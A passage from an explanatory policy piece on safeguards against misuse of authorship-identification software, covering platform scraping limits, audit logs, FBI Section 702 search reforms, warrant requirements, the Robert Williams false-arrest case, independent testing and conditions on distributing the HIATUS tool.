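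Better monitoring also reduces users' privacy. To spot a persecutor, a company has to examine what users submit, including drafts by whistleblowers checking whether their writing is recognisable. If the company keeps those drafts, a court or a hacker may later obtain them.

Websites can also make it harder to collect reference texts. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how quickly outsiders can retrieve users' posts, detecting automated copying and restricting bulk downloads. These steps would slow down anyone trying to screen a whole forum, but they wouldn't protect posts already in public archives or stop an employer from searching its own email server.

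### Controls on the searches themselves

Agencies can also limit their own searches. No known study has tested such limits on authorship software, so the evidence comes from other police and intelligence systems.

An audit log records who ran a search, when and for what reason. In 2016 the Associated Press found that more than 325 employees of US police forces had resigned or been fired or suspended for misusing confidential databases in the previous three years. Many had looked up former partners, neighbours or journalists. Logs can help catch employees who break their agency's rules, but they are much less useful when the agency's leaders order the search, because people in charge, such as the White House officials looking for "Anonymous", would be unlikely to report themselves.

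Logs are more useful against misuse when someone outside the agency reads them. Under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and the FBI can search that data for information about Americans. Justice Department audits found improper searches for people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI then required staff to opt in to searching Section 702 data and to get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches.

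The FBI's searches for Americans in data collected under Section 702, a foreign surveillance law, fell from about 3 million in 2021 to about 119,000 in 2022. One investigation of a foreign cyberattack accounted for nearly 1.9 million of the 2021 searches, so the FBI's new search requirements can't explain the whole fall. Without those searches, the drop was still about 90%, which suggests that simple obstacles can prevent many casual searches. An authorship tool could likewise require a case number and a second person's approval before comparing anyone's writing.

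A warrant requirement would mean police needed a judge's approval to use these tools. The rule could require them to name the offence, explain why each person is a possible author and report the tool's false positive rate. American law generally requires no warrant to analyse public posts, so legislators would have to create one, and it wouldn't bind a private company.

A judge's approval also offers little protection if the judge doesn't know how weak the evidence is. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, on a warrant signed by a magistrate, for a theft he hadn't committed. Face recognition software had matched his driving licence photo to a blurry security image. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition match, or because a witness picked that person from a photo line-up that was based only on the match. A similar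 rule for authorship matches would help innocent suspects, but it would do little for a correctly identified whistleblower, because investigators can usually find other evidence once they have a name.

Limiting the candidate set has a similar drawback. If police may compare a text only with writing by people they already have reason to suspect, the search excludes thousands of forum users, and a shorter list produces fewer false matches. But a short list also makes it easier to find the right person, as it did in the ICML test, so the limit doesn't protect a whistleblower who is already on an employer's list.

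Independent reviewers can test a tool before an agency relies on it. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared face recognition programs and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some ethnic groups as for others. Tests of authorship tools could check whether they produce more false matches for non-native writers. Reviewers would also need to examine the searches agencies actually run, since an accurate tool can still be used for an illegitimate purpose.

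Such conditions are easiest to impose before an agency receives the software. The US government offers HIATUS free to federal agencies and their contractors, and could require each new recipient to keep logs and open them to outside review. Agencies that already have a copy would have to agree to the conditions or be ordered to accept them.
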